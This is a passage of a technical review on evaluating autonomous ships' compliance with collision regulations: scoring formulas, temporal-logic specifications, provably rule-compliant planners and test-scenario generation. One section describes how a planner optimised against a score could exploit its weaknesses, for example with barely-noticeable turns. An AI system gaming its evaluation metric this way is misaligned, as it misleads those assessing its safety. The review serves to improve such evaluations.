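The parameters come from admiralty judgments, two standard handbooks on the rules, and captains' standing orders aboard the Coast Guard icebreaker *Healy* and the Navy submarine *Greeneville*. These are good sources for the size of a noticeable turn, but the paper gives no default for any of the four distances or for D, and evaluators are expected to adjust the other parameters to local custom. The software's designer would probably choose the values during development, and the certifying organisation or its agent would choose them for certification.

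The approach has been used a fair amount on the water. Woerner's doctoral thesis, *Multi-contact protocol-constrained collision avoidance for autonomous marine vehicles*, covers ten scenarios with up to five autonomous vessels interacting, and more than 6,150 encounters between pairs of vessels. It assesses the distance and time that the manoeuvres added, as well as safety and compliance.

### Three turns under one formula

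Suppose own ship detects the target at 4 miles in the worked encounter and never slows down. Turns are instant, and the target holds her course. Own ship could turn to starboard by 60 degrees at once, by 60 degrees when the range falls to 1 mile, or by 10 degrees at once.

Scoring these under the Rule 16 routine requires filling in the missing values. Here the preferred CPA is 2 miles, the Nautical Institute's guideline for the open sea, and the safety score falls linearly to zero at zero distance. D is 50%, like the method's other maximum deductions. The remaining parameters are the published defaults. The Rule 16 score is the product of the three columns before it.

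| Turn to starboard | CPA (miles) | Safety score | Share kept after lateness | Share kept after small turn | Rule 16 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° at 4 miles | 2.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60° at 1 mile | 0.5 | 25% | 62.5% | 100% | 16% |
| 10° at 4 miles | 0.35 | 17% | 100% | 33% | 6% |

The order looks sensible, but second and third place depend on the values the evaluator chooses. If the evaluator raises the allowance for small deductions from 30% to 35%, the 10-degree turn no longer loses anything for being small, and its score rises to 17%, above that of the late turn. If the evaluator also raises D to 80%, the late turn's score falls to 10%. Nothing in the COLREGs favours one set of values over the other, or determines whether turning late is worse than turning too little.

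The early 60-degree turn ranks first throughout because it is at least as early, as large and as wide as the others, but its score can still change. Suppose own ship has a better radar and detects the target at 12 miles, then makes the same turn at 4 miles. The formula now counts the turn as late and the score drops to 67%, so a vessel with poorer sensors would score higher for the same manoeuvre.

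Fuzzy logic offers a way to soften the cliffs. It allows a statement to be partly true, so a 25-degree turn can count as mostly "large" instead of falling on one side of a line. *Verification of collision avoidance algorithms in open sea and full visibility* (2023) takes this approach. Someone must still choose how "large" each angle is, but a small change in the turn no longer produces a sudden jump in the score. (Formulas in temporal logic can also produce a graded result, called a robustness value.)

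### What the later methods changed

Inger Hagen and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) developed Woerner's method further. Hagen's thesis, *Topics on Marine Collision Avoidance* (2022), presents their version as a way to find problem behaviour in simulated tracks without manual inspection. *Safety and COLREG evaluation for marine collision avoidance algorithms* (2023) applies the method to simulations and recorded encounters between ships in normal operation, and reports that the method identified the situations correctly and penalised undesirable behaviour.

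The NTNU method's largest practical change is to use electronic charts to adjust for shallow water and land. A vessel may make a small turn because a larger one would put it aground, and a score based only on the two ships' tracks would mark it down for that. The method also splits the stand-on vessel's penalties between stages of the encounter, and makes an allowance if that vessel has to give way to another at the same time.

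Tengesdal and Johansen built the method into a simulator and published scores for two encounters near Ålesund, Norway, in *Simulation Framework and Software Environment for Evaluating Automatic Ship Collision Avoidance Algorithms*. In the first encounter, two ships met head-on and both turned late. Own ship scored 0.83 out of 1 on Rule 14, with a lateness penalty of 0.16. The other ship turned even later and scored 0.54, with a penalty of 0.45. Both received full scores for safety. A pass-or-fail result or a score based on distance alone would have hidden the difference between them.

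Hagen's group did not claim to have found the right numbers, and their 2023 paper calls for more research into what the rules mean in angles, speeds and distances. The thesis includes a study of how ordinary ships behave, which was meant to supply numerical criteria, but concludes that the study could not fully do so. Hagen, Knutsen and colleagues (2024) continued looking for such criteria in records of real traffic, in *Exploration of COLREG-relevant parameters from historical AIS-data*.

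A formula also needs something to score, and results from different teams are hard to compare if each team invents its own encounters. At MIT, Molina (2024), in *Methods for Testing COLREGS Compliance in Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, designed a set of test cases for meetings between autonomous and conventional vessels. The cases draw on past collisions, navigational incidents and expert knowledge, and Molina kept them simple enough to run with real boats. That makes them closer to a driving test than to a marking scheme. They fill a gap that Woerner and colleagues had left open when they proposed a "road test" for autonomous vessels, but they don't remove the need to agree on the marks. (How many such cases are enough is a separate question.)

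### An average for comparing software versions

Heistand and Payne (2025), in *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres*, had a more modest aim. They work at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory with funding from the US Navy, and they wanted to know whether each new version of a vessel's software was better than the last. Their model was a teacher's marking scheme. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and the total is a weighted average:

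score = (CC + SC + numCC + numSC + CI + SI + DIS + T + 3 × MinRng + 2 × CB) / 13

CC is the size of the first turn divided by 30 degrees, and SC is the first change of speed divided by 5 knots, both capped at 1. The next two scores fall as the number of course and speed changes rises, reaching zero at ten changes. CI and SI measure how long the vessel wavered between different courses or speeds. DIS and T compare the distance and time of the trip with those of a direct run.

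The last two measures concern safety and carry extra weight. MinRng is the closest range divided by a threshold, which is 2 nautical miles in the published examples. CB applies when own ship crosses the target's bow. It is the distance at which own ship crosses, divided by the distance the target covers in six minutes. The total becomes zero if T, MinRng or CB is zero.

Heistand and Payne give two simulated crossings as examples. In the first, own ship changed course and speed several times before passing behind the target at 1.89 miles, and scored 0.74. In the second, it made one obvious turn, kept its speed and passed behind at 1.97 miles, and scored 0.99. The low marks in the first run were mostly for indecision, so the developers could see from the breakdown what to fix. The published formula for SC gives zero to a vessel that keeps its speed, which would have limited the second run to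 0.92, so they can't have used exactly that formula.

The method leaves out last-moment manoeuvres, safe speed and encounters with several vessels. Heistand and Payne set no pass mark and say the scores are for comparing runs with one another.

### What a single total can hide

An average lets high scores on some measures offset a very low score on another. Suppose a vessel makes one clear turn, wastes no time and passes 100 metres behind a ship. MinRng is then 0.03, and if every other measure is perfect, the total is 0.78. That is higher than the 0.74 for the indecisive vessel that stayed almost 2 miles away. The automatic zero doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when the range itself is zero.

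A turn in the wrong direction could have almost no effect on the score. In the worked encounter, own ship crosses about 1.2 miles ahead of the target after the 30-degree turn to port. The target takes six minutes to cover that distance, so CB gives almost full marks. CC does not depend on the direction of the turn, and MinRng is the same as for the turn to starboard. Only the measures of distance and time could distinguish the two turns, and they would reflect the longer detour rather than Rule 15's instruction to avoid crossing ahead.

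Multiplying the marks, as Woerner's Rule 16 routine does, is stricter than using the weighted average. The 10-degree turn in the table scored 6% under that routine, but would score about 76% under the weighted average if it got full marks on everything except the size of the turn and the closest range. However, multiplication penalizes only the failures that the formula measures, and a low score is hard to interpret without the individual marks. A score of 16% could mean one very bad fault or several moderate ones.

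Tengesdal and Johansen's second encounter shows how much the breakdown matters when there are several ships. Own ship met three others at once. It scored 0.95 as the stand-on vessel towards one, 0.25 towards another because it gave way late, and zero towards the third, which it met head-on and failed to give way to properly. The average, 0.40, could equally describe a vessel that was mediocre towards all three. Own ship's safety score was 1.0 against every ship, so a report that gave only safety would have shown a perfect run.

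The obvious remedy is to score each rule and each target separately and set a minimum for the most important scores, so that tidy steering cannot compensate for a near miss. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* partly follows this approach by ranking its measures instead of adding them up. Minimum scores are less useful when duties conflict and every available manoeuvre breaks one. In *Quantifying Good Seamanship For Autonomous Surface Vessel Performance Evaluation*, Stankiewicz, Heistand and Kobilarov consider strict compliance scores too subjective for such encounters and propose measures of good seamanship instead.

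### Tuning a planner to the score

A computer that can score manoeuvres can also search for ones that score higher. Tengesdal and Johansen want to use their evaluator to adjust the settings of collision-avoidance software automatically, either between runs or while the vessel is operating. Woerner and colleagues suggest that machine-learning systems could improve by learning from scored tracks of human-operated and autonomous vessels.

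Software could learn to exploit the formula's weaknesses. In the worked encounter, a 13-degree turn at 4 miles gives a CPA of 0.45 miles. If the evaluator has set a preferred CPA of 0.4 miles for a small craft, this turn scores 100% under Woerner's defaults, because it is early enough, gives a wide enough CPA and is just past the 12-degree threshold. A planner that also tried to save fuel would choose turns of about that size. The other ship's crew might easily miss such a slight change of heading, which is what Rule 8 is supposed to prevent.

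The lateness formula has a similar problem. It deducts marks for any delay after detection, so a planner tuned to it would turn as soon as a target appeared, however far away. This is the behaviour Porathe warns about, in which vessels manoeuvre too early for reasons that nobody nearby can see. A planner tuned to Heistand and Payne's average would gain very little by turning to starboard rather than port in a crossing.

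An evaluator could fix these faults without giving up scoring, by removing the abrupt change in the score, measuring lateness from a fixed range and adding a penalty for turning the wrong way. But someone has to notice each fault first, and an optimiser can try far more manoeuvres than a reviewer can inspect. It would be safer to tune a planner with one set of measures and judge it with another, including parameter values that the designers had not seen.

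*COLREG 2* (Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom, 2023) points out that the parameters for avoiding close-quarters situations may differ with the algorithm and its settings. Two planners could therefore both behave reasonably but get different scores because one happened to use the same safe distance as the evaluator. If manufacturers tuned their products to a single official score, ships would become more predictable to one another, but any mistake in the score's parameters would spread to all of them.

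### Would experienced mariners give the same marks?

A score is meant to stand in for the judgement of an experienced mariner, so it should be checked against the judgement of real mariners. Woerner and colleagues took their parameters from mariners' practice, but they did not compare the resulting scores with scores given by mariners.

Heistand and Payne plan first to adjust their method until its scores correlate with the grades that instructors give at the US Navy's Surface Warfare School Command. They would then use it to score a large number of certified ship handlers in the school's simulators, and run the autonomous software through the same scenarios. This would show where the software fell within the range of human performance, and could supply the pass mark that the method lacks. They list the comparison as future work, so the scores of 0.74 and 0.99 have not yet been checked against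 anyone's judgement.

A good correlation would not be enough. Most training runs are presumably competent or slightly flawed. A formula could rank those much as an instructor would and still give 0.78 to a vessel that passed 100 metres from another. The comparison would need to include serious failures, with particular attention to runs where the instructor and the formula disagreed.

Tengesdal and Johansen write that own ship nearly collided with one of the three vessels in their second encounter because that vessel failed to give way. Yet own ship received full marks for safety in relation to it, which suggests that the distance thresholds were too short to register what they considered a close call. They conclude that the evaluation parameters need to be better adjusted to the location, the situation and the vessels involved.

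Mariners also follow customs that contradict the rules. Woerner and colleagues mention the "Law of Gross Tonnage", the informal understanding that small craft stay out of the way of large ships even when the small craft has the right of way. They believe autonomous vessels must respect such expectations. But a small vessel that did so would lose marks under their stand-on formula, even though an instructor might well approve. Whoever sets the parameters has to decide whether the score should measure obedience to the written rules or behaviour that other sailors expect.

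Some researchers would leave that decision with a person. *A structured metric approach to compare marine collision avoidance algorithms* (Zaccone, Donnarumma and Martelli, 2024) offers its measures as an aid to human assessors, who still judge whether the vessel complied. For large simulations, Heistand and Payne suggest that the computer score every run and flag those of concern for a qualified mariner to review when needed. This makes the work manageable, but the mariner would not see a wrong-way turn that scored 0.9, because the computer would not flag it.

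## Can compliance be stated in logic and proved?

Formal logic can offer a stronger guarantee than a good score on one run, which does not ensure compliance on the next. If an engineer can write a rule as a precise formula about positions, speeds and times, a computer can check whether a recorded track satisfies it. It may even be possible to prove that a planner satisfies the formula on every track in a mathematical model. Both results apply only to the formula, so whether the vessel also obeys the law depends on how well the formula captures the COLREGs and how closely the model matches conditions at sea.

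### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for stating how measured quantities must behave over time. Its simplest statements, called predicates, compare a signal with a threshold, such as "the range is at least 1 mile". Words like "and", "not" and "if" join predicates, and temporal operators specify when they must hold. "Always" (G) means at every moment in a time window, and "eventually" (F) means at least once in it. "Until" requires one statement to hold up to the moment another becomes true.

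In the worked encounter, where own ship must give way, one way to write her duty is:

F[0–4 min] (starboard turn ≥ 30°) and G[0–15 min] (range ≥ 1 mile)

The vessel must turn at least 30 degrees to starboard within four minutes and stay at least a mile from the target for 15 minutes. These thresholds are illustrative, and none comes from the COLREGs.

The robustness value measures by how much a track satisfies the formula (positive) or violates it (negative). For a single predicate, it is the margin over the threshold. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value in its window, and "eventually" takes the largest. Margins in degrees and miles need a common scale to be comparable, so this example divides each margin by its threshold.

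Suppose own ship turns 40 degrees to starboard just after the third minute, and the target holds her course.

| Minute | Turn | Range (miles) | Turn margin | Range margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 4.00 | −1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0° | 3.15 | −1.00 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 40° | 2.81 | 0.33 | 1.81 |
| 8 | 40° | 1.58 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 11 | 40° | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 14 | 40° | 1.49 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

The largest turn margin in the first four minutes is 0.33, and the smallest range margin is 0.08. The formula joins the two conditions with "and", which takes the smaller margin, so the track satisfies the formula with a robustness of 0.08. A wide turn therefore cannot make up for a close pass, whereas in a weighted average it could.

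Taking the minimum can also give very different outcomes the same value. If own ship made the same turn just after the fifth minute, the ships would pass 0.88 miles apart, but the robustness would be −1 because the turn fell outside its window. It would also be −1 if she never turned and hit the target. The value depends on how far she had turned by the deadline, not on how late she was, so a tester needs to look at the parts of the formula separately. The choice of scale matters too, because a predicate with large numbers can mask one with small numbers. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* converts every margin into time, dividing distances by the ship's top speed and angles by her fastest rate of turn.

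A general rule also needs a condition, such as "if own ship must give way in a crossing, then...". In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, so a vessel that never meets another counts as fully compliant. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and it can inflate compliance rates. A learned planner in the same study complied in 95.7% of randomly generated scenarios, but a give-way duty arose in only 21% of them. In those, it complied 78.3% of the time. In scenarios that an algorithm picked to provoke violations, the figure was 35.9%. Training on such scenarios raised the last two figures to at least 89.2% and 71.7%, but the planner then reached its destination in about 45% of the random scenarios, down from 75%.

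### A formula for the stand-on vessel

Giving way is easier to formalise than standing on, because it amounts to making a manoeuvre by a deadline. In *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues at the classification society DNV wrote formulas for Rules 2, 6, 8 and 13 to 17, and paid most attention to the stand-on vessel's changing duties under Rule 17.

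They draw three boundaries around own ship, where a target on a collision course would be seven, five and two minutes from impact. While the target is outside the seven-minute boundary, own ship must hold her course and speed. Once the target crosses it, own ship may act, and once it reaches the five-minute boundary, she must act. The target should never get inside the two-minute boundary. A ship overtaking slowly could come very close before reaching any of these, so they add circles of fixed size, based on a safety zone around the target. They describe the times as examples that could vary with the ship and the location.

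If the autonomous vessel takes the target's place in the worked encounter and the other ship never turns, this scheme has her keep her course and speed for about seven minutes and act by 9.1 minutes. That is earlier than either of the times calculated before (10.6 and 12.4 minutes). However, the formula for Rule 17 uses only the outer and inner boundaries, so a vessel that waited until four minutes before impact could still satisfy it if she kept the target outside the two-minute boundary.

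The other formulas involve similar choices. The formula for Rule 6 sets an upper limit on safe speed, which is lower in poor visibility, in heavy traffic and near the shore. For Rule 8, only the first of several small turns counts towards a "readily apparent" change, so hesitant steering scores badly. The formula for Rule 2 requires that the two ships' safety zones never overlap. This tests whether the ships stayed apart, but not whether a departure from the other rules was justified.

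Pedersen and colleagues tried the formulas on one simulated situation. Own ship, 150 metres long, met one ship head-on and had to stand on for another crossing from port. Neither of the other ships manoeuvred. In the first run, own ship turned to starboard, clearing the head-on ship but passing close behind the crossing one. It scored −1.00 on Rule 17, −0.13 on Rule 8 and −0.02 on Rule 2 with respect to the crossing ship. In the second run, it made a full circle before turning to starboard, and every score was above zero, though Rule 8 was only just satisfied at 0.01.

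The circle scored 1.00 on Rule 17, which is surprising for a rule about keeping course and speed. The formula may have allowed the circle because own ship began it after the crossing ship came within seven minutes. Or it may count a full circle as no net change of course, which would be a loophole. Testing one situation with two hand-picked strategies shows that the formulas can tell good runs from bad ones, but not that their thresholds are right.

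### Removing the actions that break the rules

Checking tracks one at a time cannot prove that a planner always complies. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* describes a planner that is guaranteed to comply. A neural network steers the vessel, but at each ten-second step it may choose only from actions that a separate program has checked.

The work starts with a formal rulebook containing an emergency rule, three give-way rules (crossing, head-on and overtaking) and a stand-on rule. The emergency rule has the highest priority and the stand-on rule the lowest. Under each give-way rule, if an encounter lasts for 60 seconds, the vessel must make a substantial turn within 130 seconds of the encounter's start, and the risk of collision must be gone within 200 seconds.

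A diagram with six states then tracks which rule applies: none, standing on, one of the three ways of giving way, or an emergency. The researchers proved that two vessels cannot meet the conditions for more than one kind of encounter at once, so the diagram is never ambiguous. They also proved that a vessel following the diagram satisfies the rulebook.

The checking program uses the current state to decide which actions to allow. If own ship must stand on, the program allows it only to hold course and speed. If own ship must give way, the program simulates each candidate turn. The turn must change the heading by at least 20 degrees within 40 seconds, and must be to starboard unless own ship is overtaking. The program assumes that the other ship holds its course and speed, and enlarges that ship's outline as a safety margin. It allows a turn if the outlines never overlap and no risk of collision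 remains at the end. If the turn alone is not enough, the program tries longer manoeuvres, up to 200 seconds.

In every state, the program also works out all the places the other ship could reach in the next three minutes, given limits on her speed and acceleration. If own ship's present course runs into that area, an emergency controller takes over. It usually steers for a point behind the other ship's stern, but if she is nearly dead ahead, it makes a 90-degree turn first.

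The researchers built 2,000 dangerous encounters for a simulated 175-metre container ship and used 70% for training and the rest for testing. They compared the checked planner with one given no information about the rules and one rewarded for complying with them. The results are averages over ten training runs.

| Planner | Reached destination | Collided | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
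| Rewards for complying | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Rewards and checks throughout | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |
| Rewards, with checks added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |

Rewards alone made little difference to safety. Adding the checks only after training stopped the collisions and violations, but the network had not learned to reach its destination with so few choices. The checked planner also had no collisions or violations in 49 close encounters taken from a month of AIS records off the American coast, while the others collided in 0.41% of runs.

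The table shows no violations and no collisions, but only the absence of violations follows from the proof. A violation would have meant a programming error or a breach of the proof's assumptions. The absence of collisions is only an observation. The researchers had nothing to verify the emergency controller against, because the COLREGs do not define the manoeuvre that minimises risk. That controller was in charge for 6.2% of the time steps in the constructed encounters.

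They also did not prove that a compliant action always exists. They tuned the time limits by hand so that an encounter would normally begin early enough for a full give-way manoeuvre, and left a proof of this to future work.

### What the proofs assume

Two other techniques can cover every case in a model. Model checking explores every state a finite model can reach. A ship's position and heading vary continuously, so the modeller first has to divide them into steps, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Theorem proving avoids this by reasoning about infinitely many states at once, and software checks each step of the argument.

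Foster, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Towards Deductive Verification of Control Algorithms for Autonomous Marine Vehicles*, applied the theorem prover Isabelle to a model of the C-Worker 5, an autonomous survey boat. Its safety controller switches between modes, including normal, cautious and collision-avoidance modes. They proved that if the boat is heading for its waypoint in normal mode and comes near an obstacle, the controller switches to cautious mode and lowers the target speed. They also proved that a boat accelerating along its own line of travel keeps a constant heading. These theorems cover every position that meets their conditions, whereas a simulation tests one starting position at a time.

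But they left the behaviour of the collision-avoidance mode unspecified, so they proved that the controller commands the boat to slow down near a rock, but not that the boat misses it. None of the theorems concerned a COLREGs rule.

*Staying on Spec* relaxes the assumption that the other ship's motion is predictable. Instead of a single track, its software predicts an area that probably contains the other ship at each moment. The robustness value then becomes a range, and own ship acts as soon as the top of the range shows that an encounter is possible. In a laboratory tank, a one-metre model tug using this method had no collisions in 40 encounters with a model drillship. With ordinary signal temporal logic and a single predicted track, it collided in three of eight head-on encounters in waves. These samples are small, but a single predicted track does not account for the effect of waves.

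The guarantee is statistical. With very high confidence, the predicted areas contain at least 95% of the tracks the other ship could follow under the assumed conditions. In two of 60 trials with waves, the measured disturbances fell outside the assumed range.

| Work | Sensors | Ship dynamics | Other vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* | No measurement error | Own ship follows a simple motion model exactly | One power-driven ship, within set limits on speed and acceleration |
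| Foster and colleagues | Exact position and speed | A point mass, with no wind or drag | None; obstacles do not move |
| *Staying on Spec* | Motion-capture cameras, with errors small enough to ignore | Disturbances resemble those in earlier trials | One ship, whose steering resembles the simulated samples |

All of these assumptions can fail at sea. A radar error of a few degrees may make the checking program enforce the wrong rule. A loaded ship in a strong wind may take longer to turn than the model predicts, so a manoeuvre that passed the check could still bring it too close to another vessel, even though the proof is valid for the modelled ship.

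### If the target ship breaks the rules

A target can break the rules by turning when she should stand on. The checking program approved own ship's manoeuvre on the assumption that the target would hold her course, so a turn towards own ship could make the manoeuvre unsafe. If the target instead fails to give way, own ship holds her course and speed, as the stand-on rule requires, until the program detects an emergency. Rule 17 permits own ship to act earlier, but the formal rulebook has no separate stage for this.

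In both cases, safety depends on the emergency controller. The constructed tests provide some evidence that it works when a target fails to give way, because the other ships sailed almost straight and did not react to own ship. They provide much less evidence about a target that swerves at the last moment. Detecting the emergency also depends on the assumed limits. The program assumes the other ship has a top speed of 10 metres per second, about 19 knots, so a fast ferry could arrive from outside the area it calculated.

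No planner can guarantee safety against every possible target, since a faster and more agile vessel can ram a slower one. A more realistic aim is to prove that own ship never causes a collision by breaching its duties. The researchers call this legal safety, a notion from work on self-driving cars. Legal safety is harder to achieve at sea than on the road because Rule 17 eventually requires the stand-on vessel to compensate for the other ship's failure to give way.

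### When the formula departs from the law

A vessel can satisfy a formula and still break the rule behind it. The checked planner may give way with a turn of 20 degrees, well below the 35-degree minimum that Woerner and colleagues took from court judgments. Its rulebook also omits safe speed, on the grounds that the simulated ship cannot exceed its maximum speed, but that speed could be unsafe in fog under Rule 6.

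Pedersen and colleagues found a subtler problem with the low priority of the stand-on rule. If the other ship changes course so that own ship would have to give way based on geometry alone, the formal rulebook makes own ship the give-way vessel. Suppose a faster ship overtakes own ship on the starboard side, draws ahead and then cuts across her bow. Geometrically, this looks like a crossing from starboard, in which own ship must give way. But under Rule 13, the other ship is still overtaking and must keep clear until she is finally past. If own ship turned to give way, she would comply with the formal rulebook but could breach her duty to stand on.

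These mistakes are at least easy to see, because a mariner or lawyer can read the formula and object to the 20-degree figure. Nobody can do that with the weights of a neural network. Once a proof shows that the planner follows the formula, people arguing about compliance only have to argue about the formula and the proof's assumptions.

### Proofs for more than two ships

The checked planner handles only two ships, because with three the rules can contradict each other. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* instead allows a vessel to break a rule, but only when it has to. Its planner puts avoiding collisions first but does not rank giving way against standing on, because the COLREGs do not.

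Each vessel has a finite list of tracks it could follow. The program searches for equilibria, which are combinations of tracks in which no vessel could do better under its own ranking by changing its track alone. It then checks whether each remaining violation is excusable. A violation is excusable if avoiding it would have meant doing worse on a duty of higher or unranked priority, or if no track on the list could have avoided it. In simulations of seven encounters with two to four vessels and up to 164,934 combinations of tracks, every violation was excusable.

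The method would also let a regulator settle questions the law leaves open, for example by ranking giving way above standing on. The researchers proved that adding such a priority can only remove equilibria, so it never makes a previously unlawful outcome acceptable. Shipowners can add private goals, such as a shorter route, in the same way, ranked below the legal duties.

Whether a vessel is excused depends on which tracks were listed, since a longer list might have included one that broke no rule. In the simulations, vessels also coordinate by sending each other proposed tracks, and each must commit to a complete track before the encounter begins, but a trawler with a human crew would do neither.

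## Which encounters should be tested, and how many are enough?

A simulator can include things that the proofs leave out, such as radar errors, bad weather and ships that break the rules. But each run covers only one encounter, so the evidence depends on which encounters the tester chooses. Patil and colleagues tried their optimising planner on two, one with a ship approaching head-on and one with another ship also crossing from starboard. Own ship stayed at least 552 metres from the others, and Patil and colleagues called the results "regulation compliant". Two runs can show that a planner works in principle, but not what it does when the oncoming ship is 7 degrees off the bow, moves twice as fast or turns at the last moment. The researchers plan a broader evaluation.

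There are too many possible encounters to test them all. Describing a target ship's starting state takes at least five numbers: two for position and one each for course, speed and length. With ten values for each number, one target gives 100,000 starting scenes and two targets give ten billion. At one simulation per second, the two-target scenes would take about 317 years, and a third target would multiply that by another 100,000. Even this grid would be far too coarse to show where a program stops treating an encounter as head-on, because ten courses spaced evenly around the compass are 36 degrees apart.

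### Fixed catalogues

Both of Patil and colleagues' encounters come from the Imazu problems, a set of 22 encounters that researchers often use to compare planners. Bonser (2024) proposes a longer catalogue in *The AMC Test for Maritime Autonomous Navigation Systems*. The test, named after the Australian Maritime College, has 80 simulator scenarios: 32 in the open sea, 8 in restricted visibility, 20 near the coast and 20 that combine several difficulties. The system under test steers a 250-metre, a 150-metre and a 50-metre vessel through each scenario, making 240 runs. An assessor fills in a checklist and passes or fails the system on each scenario.

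The checklist contains numbers that the COLREGs lack. In the first crossing scenario, the three vessels must pass at least 2, 1.5 and 1 nautical miles from the target, and the standard for early action is 12 minutes. Bonser took the distances from industry feedback on current practice. In the worked encounter, own ship is 4 miles from the target and 14 minutes from collision. If the 12 minutes count back from the collision, own ship would have about two minutes to start turning. Patil and colleagues' planner passed about 0.3 miles from the nearest ship, so it would have failed the distance requirement even for the smallest vessel.

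A published catalogue gives every manufacturer the same test, but manufacturers can also prepare for it. Under Bonser's scheme, they receive an explanation of each failed scenario and recommendations for improvement. Developers might then fix only those cases, so that the next version of the software passes all 80 scenarios but handles other encounters no better.

### Encounters from traffic records

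AIS records show which encounters real ships have had. Frey and colleagues examined a public collection of scenes from American coastal traffic, which contained 3,222 scenes with two ships, 72 with three, 4 with four, and none with more. Only 31% of the two-ship scenes, and none of those with three or four ships, were relevant to a COLREGs test. Crews presumably avoid most dangerous situations before they develop, so records of ordinary traffic contain few difficult encounters to use in tests.

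The records also have gaps. Bolbot, Gkerekos and Theotokatos (2021), in *Ships traffic encounter scenarios generation using sampling and clustering techniques*, point out that sailing boats and fast leisure craft are a considerable hazard to autonomous ships but are often not required to carry AIS. Records contain only what has happened, so a test set built from them will miss dangers that nobody has met yet.

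Another problem with replaying a recorded track is that the recorded ship was responding to a real vessel, and it will not react if the software under test turns differently from that vessel. Simulated traffic that reacts according to the rules, as in *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation*, avoids this problem, but it follows the rules more closely than some real ships do.

*From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (2026) uses generative AI to build dangerous encounters from recorded tracks. It aims to keep the character of real traffic while producing many more varied cases. According to its review of earlier methods, few could do both.

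### Filtering and grouping

Bolbot and colleagues start from all possible encounters and narrow them down in five steps. Their example is a 75-metre cargo ship off Norway that meets a sailing boat and a 40-knot craft near the shore. Eighteen numbers describe each scene: the position, course and speed of the three vessels, and the strength and direction of the wind, waves and current.

1. The program draws scenes using a Sobol sequence, a method that spreads points more evenly than ordinary random sampling.
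2. It discards scenes that pose no immediate danger. The 2021 version kept a scene only if a target was within 1 nautical mile, would reach its closest point within 10 minutes, and would then enter a safety circle around own ship.
3. It gives each remaining scene a set of risk values. These cover how close each target and the shore will come and how soon, how many of own ship's possible courses and speeds would lead to a collision, how far she is from a safe choice, and the weather.
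4. A clustering algorithm groups scenes with similar risk values.
5. The tester runs one scene from each group.

*Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing* (Bolbot, Gkerekos and colleagues, 2022), which presents the fuller version of the method, measures how thinly the samples cover the possible scenes. With 10,000 samples, the average gap between neighbouring scenes was 18% of the range of each number describing a scene. Ten million samples reduced the gap only to 12%, which for a course is still about 44 degrees. If two numbers described each scene instead of eighteen, ten million samples would leave a gap of 0.002%.

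The grouping is meant to make up for this. In the 2022 version, the tester runs the riskiest scene in each group, assuming that a vessel that passes it will also pass the others. That is plausible if failures come from running out of time or space, but much less plausible if they come from misreading the encounter. A program that treats only targets within 5 degrees of the bow as head-on might respond correctly to a ship dead ahead but make the wrong choice for a less dangerous one at 7 degrees.

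The filter's 2021 thresholds would exclude the worked encounter, which starts with the ships 4 miles apart and 14 minutes from collision. A scene with the same geometry would qualify only once the ships were within a mile, about three and a half minutes before the collision. A test set built with those thresholds would mostly cover emergency manoeuvres and provide little evidence of whether a vessel acts "in ample time". Bolbot and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds and risk measures affect which scenes the method selects, and that the field has no agreed standard for either. They designed the process to be independent of any particular collision-avoidance system and did not run one, so they produced test scenes but no failure counts.

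### Building scenes with several ships

Since traffic records contain few difficult meetings of three or more ships, testers have to construct them. Frey and colleagues compared two methods, rejection sampling and a genetic algorithm. Both had to place every target ship within sight of own ship and on a collision course with it, while keeping the targets from colliding with one another. Rejection sampling draws scenes at random from suitable regions and discards those that break a condition. The genetic algorithm starts with a set of imperfect scenes, measures how far each is from meeting the conditions, and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones.

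They requested 1,000 scenes of each size.

| Ships, including own ship | Time per scene, genetic search | Time per scene, rejection sampling | Relevant scenes, genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 94% |
| 3 | 1.0 second | 16 seconds | 87% |
| 4 | 2.2 seconds | 1.5 hours | 82% |
| 5 | 4.9 seconds | None found in time | 77% |
| 6 | 23 seconds | None found in time | 68% |

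Random drawing works well for two ships but becomes impractical for four, because almost every scene breaks some condition. The genetic search remained fast. Frey and colleagues also measured how varied the scenes were by reducing each one to a diagram of which ship is crossing, overtaking or meeting which other ship. They used software to list every possible diagram, then counted how many the generated scenes covered. The share covered fell for both methods as the number of ships rose.

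This gives "coverage" a definite meaning. A tester can say a set includes every kind of three-ship encounter, which is more informative than saying it includes 1,000 scenes. But even complete coverage guarantees only one example of each kind, and scenes within a kind can differ greatly in angle, speed and distance. Frey and colleagues were comparing generators, so they did not run any vessel's software through the scenes.

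### Searching for failures

An adaptive search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next encounter, unlike the methods so far, which don't take the vessel's performance into account. Stankiewicz and Mullins (2019), in *Improving Evaluation Methodology for Autonomous Surface Vessel COLREGS Compliance*, applied this idea to software whose inner workings the tester cannot see, in encounters where the vessel had competing priorities. They searched for performance boundaries, where a small change in the encounter leads to a different kind of behaviour, and then grouped the results to identify distinct ways of failing. They found that conventional tests of the same kind of software did not reveal its full range of behaviour.

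It is useful to concentrate test runs around the boundary where a vessel's behaviour changes. If a vessel turns correctly for targets up to 5 degrees off the bow and holds her course beyond that, a hundred runs at 0 degrees and a hundred at 45 will not show where the change occurs. Testers can soon find it by concentrating runs between those two angles, and an expert can then judge whether it is in a sensible place.

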